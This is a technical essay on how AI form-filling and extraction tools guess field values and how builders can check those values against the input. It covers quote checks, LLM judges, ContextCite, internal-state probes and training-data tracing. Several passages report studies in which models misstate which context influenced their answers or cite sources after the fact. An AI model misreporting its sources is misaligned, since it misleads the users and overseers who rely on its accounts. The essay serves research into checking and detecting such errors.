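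Finally, the model needs a way to ask. Fara-1.5 has a separate action that pauses the task and asks the user a question. In a form, a short note beside the empty box can serve the same purpose without interrupting the user's work. "No grades found in the text you selected" is more useful than an empty box alone because the user learns that the tool hasn't searched the rest of the website.

### Test data and official records

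Some forms don't need true values. *SpiderSapien* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that explores web applications to find security flaws. To get past a form, the program has to enter values the application will accept. For example, a field for the number of hours on a project may accept only numbers, even though the page's code doesn't specify this. The program uses a language model to supply suitable entries.

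Nobody worked those hours, so any valid number will do. In the formula, *p* becomes the chance that the form accepts the entry, and *L* is close to zero as long as the data stays in the test system. Sometimes test data should include less typical values. For example, a tester checking whether a school database can handle unusual grade spans needs entries such as "K-12" as well as "K-5".

Engineers may also want a model to complete a draft that they will work on further. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) describes a system that lists ways hardware might fail. When the specification leaves part of an entry empty, a language model fills it in based on the type of component and the description of the failure. The model can fill only empty fields, so it never overwrites the specification. But engineers also need the added values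 to be marked so they can tell which ones came from the specification.

Medical records are at the other extreme. Suppose a patient leaves the question about drug allergies on an intake form blank. "None" might well be the most common answer, but a wrong entry could lead a doctor to prescribe a dangerous drug. Even if staff caught 90% of errors and each uncaught error were only as bad as losing 100 hours of someone's time, a guess that saves 20 seconds would have to be more than 99.94% likely to be right to be worth making. No realistic test of a form-filling tool could show that it is that accurate for patients who left the question blank. The form should allow "not answered" as well as "none", and the tool should ask the patient or a member of staff.

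A model can be wrong to add a guess to a legal statement even when the guess is certain to be true. If a witness doesn't give the date of a meeting, the model might infer it correctly from an email, but adding it would misrepresent what the witness said. Similarly, in the review of Olga Petrova, a comment written by the model would appear as the reviewer's own opinion. The content of such fields has to come from the person it is attributed to, so the tool should ask that person or leave the field blank.

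## Checking a suggestion against the input

Under the schema in the last section, the model marks each value as copied or not stated, but it can mark a guess as copied. The program that receives the answer therefore has to check whether the context supports the value. A text search takes the least compute, and having a second model read the page takes the most.

A check raises a *false alarm* when it flags a grounded suggestion, and gives a *false pass* when it accepts an ungrounded one. Suppose the web page of an American elementary school in Paris gives the phone number 01.99.00.12.34 and lists 120 pupils in the lower school and 95 in the upper school. The page doesn't name the country or the grades. A tool suggests the phone number with spaces instead of dots, a total enrollment of 215, "France" and "K-5". A second version of the page adds the sentence "Our sister school, Riverside, teaches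 K-5."

The input supports the phone number and the total, so a check should accept them. It should flag "France", and it should flag "K-5" on both versions of the page. The table lists the checks from least to most effort, with the result to expect from each.

| Check | Phone number | Total | "France" | "K-5", no grades on page | "K-5", page gives it for Riverside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the exact value | false alarm | false alarm | correct | correct | false pass |
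| Search after standardizing formats | correct | false alarm | correct | correct | false pass |
| Check that the model's quote is on the page | correct | correct | false pass | possible false pass | false pass |
| Search for passages with a similar meaning | correct | correct | false pass | false pass | false pass |
| Ask a second model whether the page implies the value | correct | usually correct | likely false pass | usually correct | usually correct |

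### Searching for the value

Searching the page for the exact value takes one line of code and almost no computing time. The search catches any value that isn't on the page, but it also flags values that the tool has reformatted or calculated. How much a match proves depends on the value. A ten-digit phone number is very unlikely to be on the page by chance, but "K-5" could easily describe another school.

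The program should search only the material about this school. If it also searches the completed forms that the tool sends as examples, a "K-5" saved for another school will count as a match.

Tolerant matching converts the value and the page to a common format before comparing them. The program can strip the dots and spaces from phone numbers, write all dates the same way, and ignore capitals and accents in names. Each rule prevents some false alarms but may let through values that the page doesn't support. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts measurements of solar cells from research papers and searches each paper for every number the model returns. For an efficiency of 21.3%, it accepts "21.3", "21.30", "21%" or "0.213". If it finds none of these, it deletes the value. The rounded form is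 the riskiest, since "21%" could easily refer to another cell in the same paper.

Reformatting rules don't help with the total. A safer check is to have the model list the two lines it added, so that a program can repeat the sum. If the program instead searched the page for any two numbers that add up to 215, it might find a match by chance, since a page with 40 numbers has 780 pairs.

Shabih and colleagues also check whether the numbers fit together. Under standard light, a cell's efficiency in percent should equal its current density times its voltage times its fill factor (a measure of how much of that power the cell delivers), divided by 100. Their program discards a cell if the reported efficiency differs from this by more than 0.2 percentage points. This can catch a model combining the voltage of one cell with the efficiency of another, a mistake much like the Riverside one. Searching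 the paper for the two numbers would not reveal this mistake, because both are there.

The formula holds for 99.6% of the cells in the resulting database, compared with 82.2% of the cells that people entered by hand in an older one. The program had already discarded entries that failed the check, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model was more accurate.

A label near the value is another clue. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, a system for checking the output of AI software in businesses. In the paper's example, a value gets 0.30 for an exact match, 0.40 for appearing beside the expected label, 0.15 for a valid format and 0.15 for a plausible size. An amount of €1,234.56 that appears after "Total Due:" scores 1.00. If the model swaps two digits, the amount scores 0.30, for its format and size.

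With the same weights, "K-5" would score 0.30 on the page without grades, because it is a valid and plausible grade span. On the page that mentions Riverside, it would score 0.60, because the match is exact but has no label such as "Grades:" beside it. A cut-off of 0.7 would flag both guesses, but it would also flag a correct "K-5" that the page gives in an ordinary sentence.

### A pipeline with measured errors

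*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tolerant matching works on Italian tax-court judgments. A language model, DeepSeek V3, listed the legal issues in each judgment and the laws, cases and principles cited for each issue. Code then checked each citation in up to three ways. It first searched the judgment for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation. If that failed, it converted the citations in both the model's answer and the judgment to standard identifiers and compared them. If that failed too, it looked for the citation's number and year within 100 characters of each other.

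Two tax-law experts reviewed 264 citations from 50 judgments and found 31 that the model had made up or wrongly presented as legal principles. The filter removed 29 of them, along with 7 of the 233 valid citations. This reduced the share of bad citations from 11.7% to 0.9%, or 2 of the 228 that remained. With so few judgments, the true share after filtering could be as high as 2.3%.

Both remaining errors were court decisions with the wrong court but a number and year that appeared in the judgment. Like the Riverside "K-5", they matched text about something else.

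Text search would also have missed 12 of the 20 false "principles", because those phrases appeared in the judgment but were not legal principles. The filter caught them because it also required each principle to be on a list of 182 that the experts had drawn up.

### Checking the model's quote

A builder can also require the model to quote the passage that supports each value, and have code search the page for the quote. This catches invented quotes and gives the user a passage to read. The model has to write more text, which adds a little to the cost, but the search is very fast. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026), a database took about eleven minutes to search for 5.4 million quotes, or roughly a tenth of a millisecond each.

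Wang had a model extract facts such as size and minimum temperature from descriptions of about 410,000 tropical species. The model could return nothing if a description did not contain the fact, and did so in 37% of cases. Of the values it did return, code rejected about 15% because the quote the model gave as support was not in the description. Wang does not report how many of these quotes the model made up and how many it merely reworded.

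A quote can also fail an exact search because it joins separate pieces of text. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that the model Nemotron often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph and left out the text between them. Lawyers quote this way too, but an exact search would count the result as a fabrication. The researchers therefore sorted quotes into tiers, starting with exact matches, then quotes that differ only in spacing, formatting or punctuation, and then quotes assembled from separate pieces that each appear word for word in the law. They dropped any question whose quotes included pieces not found in the law.

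Accepting quotes assembled from separate parts of the page would let the two lines of pupil numbers support the total of 215. But a model could also assemble a misleading quote. If the page says "Our school teaches in two languages" and, later, that Riverside "teaches K-5", a model could join "Our school" to "teaches K-5" and produce a false quote from words that are on the page. A program that accepts assembled quotes should at least show the user where the quote leaves out text.

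The program also has to search the same text that the model received. When Wang later checked the stored quotes, 90.12% were in the descriptions, even though every stored value had passed the earlier check. Some of the missing quotes came from a summary card that the later search did not cover. Others contained quotation marks, which the database stored with a backslash in front. The summary card can explain at most 46% of the failures, and Wang does not count those caused by quotation marks, so some may be real errors.

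A quote can appear in the input without supporting the value. The model could quote the school's address in Paris for "France" and the words "elementary school" for "K-5". Requiring the quote to contain the value, after standardizing formats, would catch both. It would also flag the total again unless the program can repeat the sum.

This requirement doesn't catch the Riverside "K-5", and a user who saw only a short quote, such as "teaches K-5", would miss the mistake. The program should display at least the whole sentence. Wang reviewed 100 quotes by hand and judged that all of them supported the value, so the true share of supporting quotes is probably at least 96%. But Wang was the only reviewer, the system was Wang's own, and the review left out the most safety-critical facts, such as toxicity.

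### Searching by meaning

Semantic search finds passages that express the same idea in different words. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It also converts the statement being checked, such as "This school teaches K-5", and the search returns the passages with the closest lists. This can find "from kindergarten until the end of fifth grade", which a text search would miss unless someone had written a rule for it. Creating embeddings takes much less computation than having a large model read the page, and a program can store them for reuse.

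Semantic search always returns a closest passage, even when no passage supports the value. A search for "France" will probably return the address in Paris, and a search for "K-5" a sentence about the elementary school. A sentence saying that the school teaches K-6 might rank even higher, although it contradicts the value. Requiring a minimum similarity score doesn't solve this, because a passage about the same subject can score high without stating the same fact. Semantic search is therefore better used to select a few passages from a long document for a person or a second model to read.

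### Asking a second model

A second model, called a *judge*, checks whether the page implies the suggested value. Of these checks, only the judge has a good chance of detecting that "K-5" refers to Riverside. It needs a full statement, such as "This school teaches grades K-5", because "K-5" alone doesn't identify the school. Wallat and colleagues describe the same problem with citations attached to a single word, such as "tallest" in an answer about penguins.

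If a page mentions Paris but not France, a model used as a judge is likely to accept "France" as the country, because its training data also included where Paris is. Builders who want to flag such values have to instruct the judge to use only the page, and test whether its verdicts rely only on the page.

The judge is the most expensive check because it has to read the page again. Piccioli and colleagues paid about a third of a cent per judgment to extract the issues with DeepSeek V3, or about $1,150 for 328,605 judgments. A judge at the same price could add a similar amount, and they note that top models can cost twenty times as much. For one school form, the cost is negligible with either kind of model, but the user may notice the delay.

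Răduță and colleagues compared matching with judges on RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which people have marked unsupported statements. They used 2,700 responses from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, split equally among descriptions written from structured records, summaries, and answers to questions. They wrote a simplified version of HALO's matching to flag responses whose facts it could not match to the source.

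They report the results as *F1*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that really contain a hallucination, and *recall* is the share of responses with a hallucination that the program flags. With *P* for precision and *R* for recall,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is 1 for a perfect program, and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The column for flagging everything follows from the paper's other figures and is not in the paper itself.

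| Responses | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of structured records | 0.654 | 0.952 | 0.776 | 0.78 | 0.667 |
| Summaries | 0.266 | 0.475 | 0.341 | 0.37 | 0.575 |
| Answers to questions | 0.207 | 0.912 | 0.338 | 0.30 | 0.569 |
| All | 0.415 | 0.842 | 0.556 | 0.52 | 0.640 |

Matching has an F1 more than twice as high on structured records as on free text, but F1 tends to be higher when there are more errors to find. About 64% of the descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 23% of the summaries and 18% of the answers. The program flagged about 840 of the 900 descriptions, and flagging all 900 would have given a slightly higher F1.

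*AUROC* is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on how common hallucinations are. It is the chance that the program rates a random response with a hallucination as more suspicious than a random response without one, so guessing scores 0.5. Matching had a somewhat higher AUROC on structured records than on free text, but was weak on both. Exact matching alone did almost as well, with an F1 of 0.551 and an AUROC of 0.627 on all responses, so tolerant matching and arithmetic checks added very little here.

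The judges were much better, with an AUROC of 0.846 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 for GPT-5.4-mini. Averaging a judge's score with the matching score lowered the AUROC slightly, to 0.841 and 0.837. Răduță and colleagues suggest giving the better check more weight, or flagging a response if either check finds a problem.

These figures may understate how well matching works on forms. The test scored whole responses containing many facts, whereas a form field has one value to look for. The descriptions were also prose generated from records, while a form-filling tool produces records from prose.

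Models used as judges also make mistakes that a text search would catch. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models can detect when a legal citation points to the wrong page. In about two-thirds of the cases where a model wrongly accepted the page, it described the page's support for the point with phrases such as "expressly states" or "directly supports". Some of the legal passages quoted the cited source word for word. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted the page in the hard cases with such quotations, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time.

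It therefore makes sense to run the quickest checks first and not let a judge overrule a missing quote. A judge is needed when the match is a short, common value like "K-5", but not when it is a phone number. Each check can catch errors that the others miss. Răduță and colleagues describe the share of errors that gets through as the product of the shares that each check misses, so two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. This is true only if the checks miss errors independently, and they don't always, so adding checks helps less than the calculation suggests. For example, the Riverside "K-5" passes the exact search, the tolerant search and the quote check because "K-5" is on the page.

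### Developer tools that return the passage

Builders don't have to write all of this themselves. *Introducing LangExtract* (Goel and Kiraly, 2025) announced a free library from Google that uses a language model to extract information, records where each item appears in the source text, and can highlight it there. On PyPI's *LangExtract* page, the developers warn that a model sometimes takes an item from the examples in the prompt instead of from the input, which may also have happened with OmniFill's grade levels. If the library can't find such an item in the input, it gives the item no position, so a program can filter it out. The developers also note that the library is not an officially supported Google product.

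The position applies only to the extracted words, not to attributes the model adds. Goel and Kiraly explain that these attributes can come from the model's own knowledge. In the documentation's example, the model extracts "Lady Juliet" from a sentence and could add that she is a daughter of the Capulet family, a fact that isn't in the sentence. A form-filling tool could extract "Paris" with its correct position and attach "France" to it. To avoid presenting "France" as grounded in the input, the tool should treat attributes as guesses unless it has checked them separately.

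The recorded position can also be wrong when a value appears more than once. The library's version for the programming language Elixir, described in HexDocs' *Alignment and Spans*, first tries to place all the extracted items together. If that fails for an item, it uses the first exact match in the text. If the page gives K-5 first for Riverside and later for the school itself, the tool's "K-5" would be correct but could link to the sentence about Riverside.

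Anthropic's Claude models have a built-in citation feature. According to *Citations*, Anthropic's guide for developers, the software splits documents into sentences, and the model points to the sentences that support each part of its answer. The software then copies those sentences from the document, so the model cannot misquote them. An earlier version of the guide said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A valid pointer shows only that the sentence exists. The sentence may not support the value, but a user who sees the whole sentence about Riverside can spot the mistake.

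The feature slightly increases the amount of text the model has to read, but Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output. The feature can't cite images or scanned PDFs without readable text. For other PDFs, the citation gives a page range instead of an exact position.

The feature doesn't work well with prompts that ask only for JSON, a common format for structured data, and may return few or no citations for them. Anthropic recommends asking for one line per field, with a citation for each, and converting the lines into structured data afterwards. The builder's program then has to check that each value is allowed, because no schema enforces this. It also has to check that each field has a value and a citation, since Anthropic guarantees neither.

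A value without a citation may still come from the input, because the model receives a document's title and any background notes that the builder adds but can't cite them. Builders should put any text that may contain a value in the body of the document, where the model can cite it.

### Real quotes that are irrelevant or added afterwards

A source that is in the input may still have little to do with the point the model cites it for. After the citation filter was applied to the tax judgments, the experts considered only about 73% of the remaining citations relevant to the issue the model had attached them to. Most of the irrelevant citations did appear in the judgment. The model's stated reason for a citation matched the judge's use of it in about 80% of cases.

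A supported value can also be false because the source is wrong. The species descriptions that Wang used were written by a language model. A quote check can confirm that a temperature is in the description, but it can't rule out that this model invented it.

Even when a passage supports a suggested value, the model may not have used that passage. Wallat and colleagues point out that if a system writes an answer first and then searches for sources, the citations can't reflect how it reached the answer. This applies to every search in this section when it runs after the tool has filled in a value, though the passage it finds can still help a user check the value.

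Citations that a model writes along with its answer may also be added after the fact. Wallat and colleagues put the rate at 57% in 2024, but later work suggests treating that figure with caution. They counted only answers that repeated the words they had planted in another passage. Khan and Bhuyan found that 60 to 74% of their models' answers contained the same words even with nothing planted, because the models had written those words in the first place.

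Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran their own tests with and without the planted words. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The new answers cited that passage 79 to 90% of the time with the planted words and every time without them, so the high rate isn't evidence that the words led the models to cite carelessly. In their main test, the models cited the altered passage for the claim only when it contained the planted words, so the words did cause the citations to move.

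## Finding out whether the model used the input or its training

Khan and Bhuyan used planted words to show what can change a citation, but a builder usually cares more about what changes the answer. A tool that enters "K-5" whatever the page says will be right about more than half of US elementary schools and wrong about every K-6 school, including those whose pages state their grades clearly. When a page does say "K-5", checking that it supports the answer won't reveal that the tool ignored it. The tester has to change the input or look inside the model.

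### Deleting a passage

The simplest change is to delete a passage and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. A model gives each word of an answer a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. The product can be tiny for a long answer, so researchers work with its logarithm. For a response *R*, a request *Q*, a context *C* and a passage *s*, the drop is

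drop(*s*) = log *p*(*R* | *C*, *Q*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *s*, *Q*).

A drop of zero means deleting the passage did not change the answer's probability, and a drop of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means deleting it halved that probability.

In the invented example below, the tool has a "school profile" paragraph for each of two schools. The first says that the school teaches K-6. The second gives the school's enrollment but not the grades it teaches.

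| Suggestion | Log-probability with the profile | Log-probability without it | Drop | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "K-6" | −0.05 | −3.00 | 2.95 | 95% to 5% |
| "K-5" | −0.51 | −0.60 | 0.09 | 60% to 55% |

The answer "K-6" depends on the profile, but "K-5" hardly does. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) counts a passage as relevant if deleting it changes the probability of the answer by a factor of at least two. Deleting the first profile changes the probability of "K-6" by a factor of 19, while deleting the second changes the probability of "K-5" by a factor of less than 1.1.

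The small drop for "K-5" doesn't show that the guess came from training, because the model may have relied on another part of the context. In the OmniFill study, the guessed grade levels could have come from training or from the completed forms in the prompt. Deleting those forms and scoring "K-5" again would have helped to show which. If "K-5" still scored 60% with only the school's name and the form's labels left, the model must have learned in training which grades go with such a school.

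### ContextCite deletes passages at random

Deleting passages one at a time takes one model run per passage, which is slow for a long document. It can also miss the source of a fact that appears twice on the page. Suppose "K-6" appears in both the page's title and the profile. Deleting either one leaves the other, so the probability stays at 95% and both passages appear irrelevant.

ContextCite deletes random subsets instead. It splits the context into sentences, keeps or deletes each one with equal chance, and records the probability of the original answer. After repeating this a few dozen times, it fits a linear model,

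log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side is the logit of the probability, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.

In the example with two mentions of "K-6", about a quarter of the random subsets lack both, and in those runs the probability falls to 5%. The linear model then gives each mention about half of the total effect instead of none.

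A typical answer depends on only a few sentences in the input. ContextCite therefore fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero. This lets it work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, it used 32 runs to score the 98 sentences of a text about Antarctic weather.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, using questions about Wikipedia articles and summaries of news stories. With 32 runs, the method did at least as well as deleting sentences one at a time, and better than choosing the sentences closest in meaning to the answer.

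ContextCite can also find a passage that misled the model. If a tool takes "K-5" from the sentence about Riverside, the sister school, deleting that sentence will make "K-5" much less likely. A search for supporting passages should find none, so the user learns that something is wrong but not where the value came from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two checks by asking a model whether the most influential sentences support the answer. Llama-3-8B was better at detecting its own wrong answers when given only those sentences than when given the whole context.

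Citations and deletion tests can disagree even when the citations are correct. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that received ten documents and cited exactly the two a human annotator would have chosen. Deleting one of those two had little effect, while deleting any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Some of the changes in this single example may have been unrelated to the documents' content.

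Deleting text also changes the length of the input and the context of the text that remains. Even irrelevant text can affect an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier research in which adding a passage, relevant or not, made models abandon what they had learned in training in more than 60% of cases. A tester should therefore also delete unrelated passages of similar length, and count a drop only if it is clearly larger than the drops those deletions cause.

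### When the page and the model agree

Deletion works poorly when the page says "K-5" and the model would have guessed "K-5" anyway. If the page raises the probability of "K-5" from 60% to 95%, deleting the only sentence that states the grades lowers the log probability by 0.46, a factor of about 1.6, so that sentence counts as irrelevant under the factor-of-two rule. For a high school where the model would have guessed "9-12" with 90% probability without the page and 95% with it, the drop would be 0.05. A low score can mean that the passage has nothing to do with the answer, or that the model had already learned the same thing in training.

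*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested whether existing methods can tell these cases apart. The researchers trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from that collection and three from another that they had kept out of this training. They then scored the passages with ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

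| Measure | What it compares | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model context attribution score (BCS) | The model's accuracy with and without the top-ranked passages, before the extra training | 0.13 to 0.70 |
| Cross-model context attribution consistency (CAC) | The ranking of passages before and after the extra training (1 means identical) | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Attribution preservation score (APS) | The harmonic mean of BCS and CAC | 0.20 to 0.48 |
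| Source separation precision (SSP) | The share of passages assigned to the right collection (0.5 is chance) | 0.52 at best |

BCS is based on how much accuracy the model gains from having all the passages. It is calculated by multiplying the share of that gain the model keeps with only the top-ranked passages by the share it loses without them, then taking the square root. With only TracLLM's top two passages, for example, Qwen3-8B kept 79% of the gain, and without them it lost 63%, so BCS is √(0.79 × 0.63) ≈ 0.70. TracLLM could therefore find useful passages, but its ranking changed a great deal once the model had learned some of the same material, with a CAC of only 0.34.

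The SSP result of 0.52 is the most relevant to a form-filling tool, but the correct label for a passage is the collection it came from, not the source the model used when it answered. Trinh and colleagues also calculated SSP only on questions that the model, after the extra training, could answer without any passages. Deleting a passage should make little difference to those answers, whichever collection it came from. The result is good evidence that a low score can't distinguish an irrelevant passage from a redundant one, but weaker evidence that no method could.

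The changed rankings aren't clearly a fault either. After the model learns the fact, its answer depends less on the passage, and a deletion test measures that dependence. Trinh and colleagues argue that the passage's score should still stay the same, because the passage continues to contribute to the answer. Someone who wants to know whether the passage states the answer can check for support instead of using a deletion test.

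### Changing the fact on the page

A tester can learn more about the overlapping case by changing the fact instead of deleting it. For example, the tester can change "K-5" on the page to "K-6" and run the tool again. Wallat and colleagues list a similar condition for a faithful citation: altering the relevant information in the cited document should change the answer, or at least the evidence the model uses for it.

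Jeripity Venkata ran such a test on commercial models, asking 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film and putting a single sentence with a wrong answer before each one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These models would presumably also copy "K-6" from a page, even if they would have guessed "K-5" without it.

The models followed the sentence less often if they had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, with rates falling to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. All five models in the study were less likely to follow it when the fact was about a well-known subject. A tool that guesses "K-5" before it sees the school profile may therefore be less likely to accept "K-6". The instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt told the models to use their own knowledge, they followed the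 sentence in only 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

The tester has to change every detail on the page that points to the original answer. Jeripity Venkata discusses an older study in which models kept their trained answer 47% of the time, and attributes this to passages where the researchers had replaced a name but left other details that fitted the original. A page that says "K-6" in one line and "our fifth-graders, the oldest pupils in the school" in another would have the same problem.

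Changing the fact in the input shows whether the model follows the input or its training when they disagree. It can't show which one the model used when they agreed, because the test removes the agreement. A builder may not need to know that, because the tool does harm when it ignores a page that lists "K-6", and the test measures whether it does.

### Reading the model's internal states

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't show whether a model used a document, so researchers have to examine the computation. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is reading an answer from its input or recalling it from training.

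To train a probe, researchers need answers whose source they already know. Brink and colleagues created them with AttriWiki, a procedure that leaves the model only one source at a time:

1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose a name in it, such as that of a person or place.
2. Ask the model for the name in three different ways without showing the passage.
3. If the model gets it right at least once, delete the name from the passage, so that the model has to recall it from training.
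4. If the model never gets it right, leave the name in, so that the model has to read it. Delete another name instead, so that both kinds of passage have something missing.
5. End the passage with a cue such as "The river is called", and record the hidden states while the model completes the sentence.

The main probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states from all the layers, **h̄** = Σ *α*ₗ**h**ₗ, and calculates the probability that the model recalled the answer as

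*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h̄** + *b*))).

Training sets the layer weights *α*ₗ, the vector **w** and the number *b*. Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "read" and "recalled". At the end of the name, a slightly more complex probe scored 0.96, and this simple one came within about 0.01 of that. At the first word of the answer, the simple probe scored 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers given only the text of the passage scored about 0.66, so the wording contains some information about whether the answer was read or recalled, but the hidden states contain much more.

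The probes also worked on two other sets of questions without further training. They were right 92% to nearly 100% of the time on SQuAD, whose questions come with a paragraph containing the answer, and 96% to nearly 100% on WebQuestions, whose questions come without one. A probe could get these scores just by detecting whether a paragraph was present, so Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with random paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled.

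A harder check used paragraphs that contained the right answer in an unrelated context, like a page that gives "K-5" for another school. The simple probe's score fell to 0.72, and the more complex probe's score fell almost to chance.

When both the paragraph and training could supply the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as read from the paragraph. This may well be right, since models tend to follow the text they are given even when it contradicts their training. But there is no independent record of which source the model used in these cases, so this figure can't be checked as the others can.

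The probe might help find errors. A model made up to about 70% more errors when it could answer from its training but used an irrelevant paragraph instead, and about 30% more when it needed the paragraph but used its training.

The probe has serious limits for a form-filling tool. Brink and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial models. A probe reads a model's hidden states, so using one requires access to the model's weights, and each model needs its own probe. The procedure also excluded numbers and dates, so nobody has shown that the probe works on phone numbers, enrollment figures or grade spans.

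Another approach compares the model's hidden states with and without the page. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, used this comparison to predict whether a Wikipedia passage was old enough to have been in a model's training data. Across nine versions of open models, the AUROC was 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how likely the model found the text. The signal disappeared on one other benchmark. Where it works, it shows only that the model might be able to recall the passage, and Yu and colleagues say that it doesn't identify the source of a particular answer.

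### Asking the model where its answer came from

A builder can ask any model for its source, but the reply is unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven leading models factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user. Each model had to end its response with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none".

To check this line, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it in at most one rerun. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three reruns or hadn't followed the suggestion in the first place. They left out the remaining cases, where the model gave that answer in two reruns.

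Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the influential ones and 23% of the others. *Balanced accuracy* averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it doesn't. For GPT-5.5 this is (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66, and no other model scored higher. Random answers would score 0.50.

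Those results are for suggestions from a user. Models may credit a web page more often, so the figures don't directly give the error rate for a form-filling tool. They do show that a model can change its answer because of something in the context and then not mention it when asked.

Training can improve a model's statements about which information changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own responses with only the final line corrected. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Telling the model to name only information that had changed its answer helped much less. Training on user suggestions alone made the model's statements about other kinds of information less accurate, so a developer would have to include web pages and saved forms in the training data.

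*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated how models produce statements about where their answers came from. Four open models read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. They answered "Paris" both when the document said that the capital was Paris and when it was about snow, but they reported the document as the source in the first case and their own knowledge in the second.

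The researchers tested whether the model uses the document again when it reports where its answer came from. After the model had answered, they replaced or removed the document's stored internal states but kept those for the question and answer. The report never changed, even though the model could quote the new document. They then copied in the states for the question and answer from a run with a different document. The wording of the question and answer stayed the same, but every report changed to match the other run.

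The reports therefore depend on some internal state left over from answering. This is encouraging, because a model that only reread the document would just be checking again whether the document supports the answer. But the leftover state may reflect that the document contained the answer, not that the model used it. The researchers also kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so their 100% figure is evidence of how the reports arise, not of how accurate they are.

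A model may be less accurate about whether it was given a word or made it up if it is asked later. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) had six open models complete word pairs. The prompt supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. When asked immediately, the models always recognized their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. The models were small or fairly old, but a tool that needs to track which values it guessed should still record this as it fills in each field, rather than ask the model at the end of a long form.

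### Tracing a value to the training data

If the model didn't get "K-5" from the context, a builder might want to find the training text the model learned it from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for this text. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, with 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

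OLMoTrace finds the parts of a response that appear word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the developers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so one lookup finds the longest match starting at any word of the response. The tool keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

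A match does not show that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The model may have learned the fact from other documents that state it in different words. It may also have copied the value from the context, and a "K-6" taken from the school's page will still have plenty of matches in the training data. A common value such as "K-5" appears in so many documents that no single one is likely to have made much difference.

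Tracing can also miss the true source if the wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer pieces of code the tool no longer ranked the true source first.

To show that a training document caused an answer, someone would have to retrain the model without that document, which is far too expensive. *Influence functions* instead estimate this effect from how each training example changes the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues say that these work on a small scale but take too much computation for trillions of tokens. Even a perfect estimate for "K-5" would probably divide the influence among thousands of school websites, so the user would learn nothing about this school.

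### What works through a commercial interface

Many builders can only send text to a commercial model and receive text back. They can't use probes, which need the model's hidden states, or OLMoTrace, which needs its training data. Probing an open model instead would only show how that model reached its own answer. ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer under many versions of the input, so builders can use it only if the interface provides those probabilities.

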